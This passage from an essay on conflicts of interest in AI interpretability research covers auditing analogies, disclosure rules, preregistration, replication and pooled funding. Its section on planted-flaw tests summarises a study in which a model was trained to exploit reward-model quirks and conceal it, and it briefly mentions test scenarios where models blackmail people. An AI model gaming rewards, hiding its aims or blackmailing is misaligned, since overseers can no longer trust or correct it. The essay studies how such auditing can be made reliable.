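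Evidence that auditors do worse audits when they sell other services to the same client is mixed. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found in 2002 that companies paying their auditors more for other services showed more signs of manipulated earnings. Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew used different measures in 2003 and found no systematic effect. The ban may still be sensible, because investors can't tell which auditors have kept these fees from influencing their audits, but it has weaker experimental support than the Gujarat reforms.

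### How the OpenAI agreements compare

| Safeguard | Gujarat experiment or US accounting rules | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of examiner | Gujarat assigned auditors at random | OpenAI chose the four organisations |
| Payment | Gujarat used a central pool and a fixed fee | No central pool |
| Repeat checks | Engineers in Gujarat remeasured a random sample | The four groups mostly have separate tasks |
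| Other services | US rules bar an auditor from several kinds of work for the same client | Goodfire debugs models and also publishes findings about them |
| Ownership | A US auditor cannot be independent of a client that owns its shares | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, but no purchase followed |
| Later employment | Audit staff generally wait a year before taking a client's top finance jobs | OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |

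Under OpenAI's general policy, outside testers can receive money or subsidised computing, and the amount does not depend on their results, according to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This addresses one part of the payment problem. In Gujarat's old system, auditors' fees did not formally depend on their results either, but auditors still had a reason to please the plants because the plants decided whether to hire them again.

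Under rules like the SEC's, OpenAI could still hire Goodfire to monitor its training runs, but it would need another firm for the official assessment. The reported talks alone would not have disqualified Goodfire, since OpenAI never agreed to buy it. Anthropic's small stake would be a more direct problem, because under those rules Goodfire could not act as Anthropic's independent auditor while Anthropic owned any Goodfire shares.

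Deception in an AI model is harder to measure than pollution. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but no such limit exists for deception, and two competent interpretability teams may disagree about what a pattern in a model means. Other researchers could therefore repeat an assessment only if they had access to the same private model and could try different methods. Even then, a disagreement might reflect the difficulty of the science rather than bias.

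Random assignment would also work less well for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could take the same measurements. Only a handful of organisations can investigate a frontier model, and they have different skills. A lottery might assign METR to analyse activations and Goodfire to judge a company's safety procedures. A funder could instead choose among suitable groups without giving the developer a say, though the developer would still have to give the chosen group access.

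Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle here than in either of the older systems. A chimney reading reveals little about how a factory makes its products, while a report on a model's internals can reveal trade secrets or weaken safeguards. OpenAI therefore has a legitimate reason to redact some evidence and screen the people who see it. But it could also use that power to protect its reputation, and outsiders cannot always tell why it made a redaction.

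The examiners' legal positions also differ. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a plant, and a financial auditor signs a formal opinion that investors rely on. Goodfire has promised neither. Nobody has accused it or the other three organisations of falsifying results. OpenAI's engineers can use Goodfire's findings without treating the company as an auditor, but a government or customer deciding whether to trust an OpenAI model would have much less reason to rely on those findings unless another group, with no product that depends on the result, had confirmed them.

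## Which safeguards reduce these conflicts, and how well do they work?

An independent assessor can check a few important claims, but most interpretability results appear in papers that nobody will audit. Researchers in other fields have tried several ways to make such papers more trustworthy. The most popular is disclosure, although the evidence that it works is fairly weak.

### What the main conferences make authors disclose

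Disclosure lets readers see who paid for a study and allow for bias. It can't supply a missing experiment or change which topics a company funds. Among the three main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (2026) has the most detailed rule. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires less disclosure, and ICLR leaves disclosure up to authors.

| Conference | What authors disclose | Who sees it | Salary and equity |
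|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Outside support for the work, and other relevant financial relationships, over the previous 36 months | Readers of the final paper | Covers pay from other employers but exempts the main one; does not mention equity |
| ICML 2026 | Financial or other substantial conflicts that people could reasonably think influenced the paper | The organisers at submission; readers later get a brief summary | Mentions neither |
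| ICLR 2027 | Nothing compulsory; conflicts and sponsorship are suggested topics for an optional ethics statement | Readers, if the authors write one | Mentions neither |

Under NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*, researchers must declare relevant revenue "paid or promised to be paid", whatever the amount. A professor who earned $1,000 for a talk at Goodfire would have to declare it, but a Goodfire employee with shares worth $2.5 million would only have to list the company as their affiliation. Readers could guess that the employee owned shares, but not how many. The rule works better for joint appointments, since a professor who lists only a university must still declare a part-time job at Google.

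Reviewers usually don't see authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures. NeurIPS authors add them after acceptance, and ICML normally hides them from reviewers to protect authors' anonymity. NeurIPS does not assign papers to reviewers who have shared an employer with an author in the past three years. That rule doesn't cover shareholders, so a Google employee could review an Anthropic paper even though Google's parent company owns a large stake in Anthropic. None of these rules applies to papers that a company publishes only on its own website.

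Authors don't always comply with disclosure rules. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than 1,000 recipients of Meta grants or fellowships on the company's research blog, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. These figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure because one counts people and the other counts papers. Stronger evidence is that some authors acknowledged company funding and declared no competing interests in the same paper.

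### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can increase the bias it is supposed to correct. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment. Some of the 147 students examined jars of coins closely and advised the others, who saw each jar briefly from a distance and had to estimate its value. The estimators always earned more for accuracy, while the advisers earned more for either accurate or high estimates, depending on their group.

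| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who didn't, but the advisers had raised it by $4.00. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

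The students tended to undervalue the jars, which makes the estimators' errors hard to interpret. A follow-up experiment therefore used house prices, which people estimated more accurately. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when their pay depended on accuracy, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed conflict of interest and $255,000 when the conflict was disclosed.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, again found that disclosure can make advice more biased. They then let advisers refuse the conflict. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the incentive to mislead, compared with only 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. The average advice was also much less biased with disclosure. Disclosure may therefore work best as a deterrent. Academics could turn down consulting work that they would be embarrassed to declare, but company researchers can't easily avoid a conflict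 that comes from their salaries.

Interpretability papers also differ from advice about coins because readers can examine the evidence. But Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is obviously lying, and that real bias is often unintentional. A researcher who sincerely believes in a method probably wouldn't seem to be lying.

Expert readers may not use declarations of conflicts of interest when they judge a paper. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal, in which only some reviewers saw the authors' declarations. Maderer (2019) reports that seeing them did not change the reviewers' recommendations or their ratings of the papers' quality, even when the authors had declared a conflict.

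Disclosure is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and lets other researchers study funding effects. An interpretability group could list each author's equity, vested or unvested, in any company whose value the result might affect. Researchers may reasonably object to publishing their wealth. Broad ranges, such as "under $100,000" or "over $1 million", would protect some of their privacy and give readers most of the information they need.

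### Preregistration

A team preregisters an experiment by publishing its main question, measure and analysis plan before it sees the results. This makes it harder to change the measure afterwards or hide that the experiment took place.

The best-known evidence on preregistration comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 later trials, which had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) did. Neither industry co-sponsorship nor the use of placebos explained the change.

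Such a large fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused it. Ordinary treatment had improved by 2000, which left new drugs less room to help, and researchers may already have tested the most promising ideas. Journals were also tightening their reporting standards. There is some evidence that registration contributed, because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which researchers might once have presented as the main result.

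Interpretability researchers have similar freedom when they choose a layer to steer. Suppose steering works 30% of the time at each of ten layers, and a team runs 50 trials per layer. On average, the best-scoring layer will appear to work about 40% of the time by chance. If the team then registers that layer and runs new trials, the expected success rate is 30%.

Teams could register any experiment with a definite comparison or prediction, such as whether an SAE detects harmful requests better than a probe, whether steering with a "desperate" pattern increases blackmail in new scenarios, or whether independent raters find one main job in 90% of neuron poles. Teams could not usefully register a search through thousands of features for something interesting, because they don't know what they will find. Forcing them to guess would waste time and might discourage exploration that produces new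 ideas. They can instead explore half of their data freely, then register what they expect to see in the other half.

Registration is harder to enforce when a company controls the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that one of the preregistered studies in Meta's 2020 election research disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the result. They warn that a company could run the analysis privately first and submit only the plans it knows will produce favorable results. Timestamped records of every training run would help, but only if outsiders could inspect them.

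Registration does little good if researchers don't publish disappointing results. NeurIPS has a category for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result, though it warns that the standard will be high. Companies could report other negative results in informal outlets such as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

### Replication when the model is private

Replication can catch honest mistakes as well as biased ones. An outsider repeating an interpretability experiment needs:

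- the parameters of the model, and of any SAE or probe that the researchers trained
- the code, including the settings that the researchers chose by hand
- the prompts, datasets and labels, with any examples that the researchers excluded
- a list of the runs that failed or that the paper leaves out

The conferences encourage most of this but don't strictly require it. NeurIPS asks authors to explain why their code isn't self-contained, and ICLR strongly encourages a reproducibility statement, but neither asks for a full list of failed runs.

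A compulsory rule would probably increase sharing, but sharing doesn't guarantee that results can be reproduced. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2018) studied the psychology journal *Cognition*, which began requiring authors to share their data in 2015. The proportion of papers with usable data rose from 22% to 62%. The team then tried to reproduce the main numbers in 35 of these papers. It reproduced them in 11 papers without help and in another 11 with help from the authors. In the other 13, at least one number still didn't match.

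When a model is private, outsiders have to test the claim on another one. A researcher who wanted to repeat Anthropic's experiment on emotions and blackmail could proceed as follows:

1. Choose an open-weight model and check that it sometimes blackmails people in the test. If it never does, the experiment can't show whether "calm" reduces blackmail.
2. Generate new stories and recalculate the emotion patterns from the open model's own activations. Claude's patterns would be meaningless in another model, even if Anthropic released them.
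3. Steer at a similar relative depth, about two-thirds of the way through, and set the strength in proportion to the size of the model's usual activations.
4. Steer with random patterns of the same size as well, to check that any strong disturbance doesn't have the same effect.

Replicating a company's finding on an open model would suggest that the finding is general, but a failure to replicate it would be harder to interpret because the models differ. Anthropic could make failures easier to interpret by running its own code on an open model and releasing everything from that run. This would mainly take engineering time, and the company would not have to reveal anything about Claude's design. Some methods may work only on the most capable models, so a company could fairly object to a rule that rejected every result not reproduced on an open model.

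### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers who explain an ordinary model rarely know the right answer, so they can easily accept an explanation that suits them. In a test where the organisers plant a flaw in the model, the organisers know the right answer and the people looking for the flaw don't.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere ran the most prominent test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these quirks and to conceal that it was doing so. The model then also exploited quirks it had only read about, which suggests that it had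 acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The teams had three days to discover this aim, and only the team without access to the model's internals failed.

The test gave Anthropic's methods a real chance to fail, but with only four teams, it provides little evidence about which tools mattered. If one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance it would be the team without access to the model's internals. The invented documents in the training data also gave the successful teams strong clues.

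A more informative test would use perhaps 20 models, half of them with no planted flaw, and give interpretability tools to randomly chosen teams. Including models without planted flaws would show how often teams report a flaw that isn't there. Another organisation should choose the flaws, since a company testing itself may pick ones that its tools handle well. Researchers working with Anthropic have since released a version of the flawed model based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so outsiders can now try other methods on it.

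The main objection to testing interpretability methods on models with planted flaws is that these flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a method would catch a dangerous model, but failing is a good reason not to rely on the method. Training many flawed models also takes a lot of computing power.

### Paying for research from a common pool

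Companies can put money into a common fund and let an independent body decide who receives it. This mainly addresses bias in the choice of topics and researchers. As with the central payment of auditors in Gujarat, the recipient no longer has to please a particular company.

The Health Effects Institute has worked roughly this way since 1980. It studies air pollution and gets about half of its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two studies that linked fine particles to early death. The institute paid an outside team to reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings, which supported stricter regulation. This case shows that an institute partly funded by industry can still produce results that are unwelcome to industry, though it doesn't prove that such an institute is always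 impartial.

AI companies have tried a smaller version of the air pollution institute. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropists, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. A non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund at first. In 2025 the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over, which made the fund less independent than the air pollution institute.

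Pooling companies' donations in one fund removes the reason to favour one donor over another, but the donors still share some interests. None would welcome evidence that a whole class of models is unsafe to sell. They can also stop paying after a result they dislike, so the fund should require commitments of five years or more. A government could make payment compulsory. Italy, for example, has charged drug companies 5% of what they spend on promotion to doctors and used part of the money for independent research. Companies would object to an extra tax, and a badly run fund might choose worse projects than the companies would.

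Public grants avoid the interest that industry donors share, but public money is scarce. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for research on misinformation totaled $267 million over four years. Public funders can also reinforce industry's choices if they reward output that company money helped to produce, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

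### Recusal and waiting periods

Recusal keeps someone with a conflict out of a particular decision. A waiting period keeps them out for a limited time after a job change, such as when a researcher leaves Anthropic for an assessor. These rules address loyalty to a past employer and hope of a future job.

Evidence from other industries on whether the prospect of a job makes people more lenient is mixed. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that credit rating analysts who left to work for companies they had rated had inflated those companies' ratings before moving. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skills. An interpretability researcher hoping for a job at a company might likewise try to impress it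 by finding real faults.

An assessor could bar staff from examining a company if they had worked there in the past year or still owned shares in it, and from joining a company for a year after assessing it. Under the second rule, someone who had to turn down a $315,000 salary for a year and take a job paying half as much would lose more than $150,000, so the assessor might have to pay more to recruit good people. Because the field is so small, strict rules could also exclude the few people who know how a company's models work. Former employees could still explain the systems to colleagues, who would do the assessment and write the conclusions.

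### A checklist applied to Anthropic's introspection paper

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* in October 2025. He injected the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the thought and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 runs without an injection, it never reported one.

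| Question | Answer for this paper |
|---|---|
| Does the paper reveal the author's employer and equity? | It names Anthropic but does not mention equity |
| Does the result favour the employer? | Partly. It makes Claude look sophisticated, but a model that can monitor its own thoughts might also be better at hiding them |
| Did the author register the main test? | No public registration. The 20% figure comes from the best settings, so it may be somewhat too high |
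| Does the paper test simpler explanations? | Yes. It includes runs without an injection, and checks whether steering just makes Claude more likely to answer "yes" |
| Does it report failures? | Yes. The model failed in most trials, and Lindsey calls the ability unreliable |
| Can outsiders repeat it on the same model? | No, because Claude's parameters are private |
| Has anyone repeated it on an open-weight model? | Yes, with mixed results |
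| Did the funder's competitors or critics have a say in the design? | No. Anthropic paid for the work and controlled access to the model |

The replication on an open-weight model is the most useful entry. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) also reports a success rate of about 20%, using the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Performance fell sharply when the question changed, for example when the model had to pick the concept from a list. The basic result therefore doesn't seem to be an artefact of Anthropic's choices, but "introspective awareness" may overstate an ability that depends so much on the question's wording. A registered test of both Claude and an open model, with new concepts and several differently worded questions, would show how much of the ability remains.
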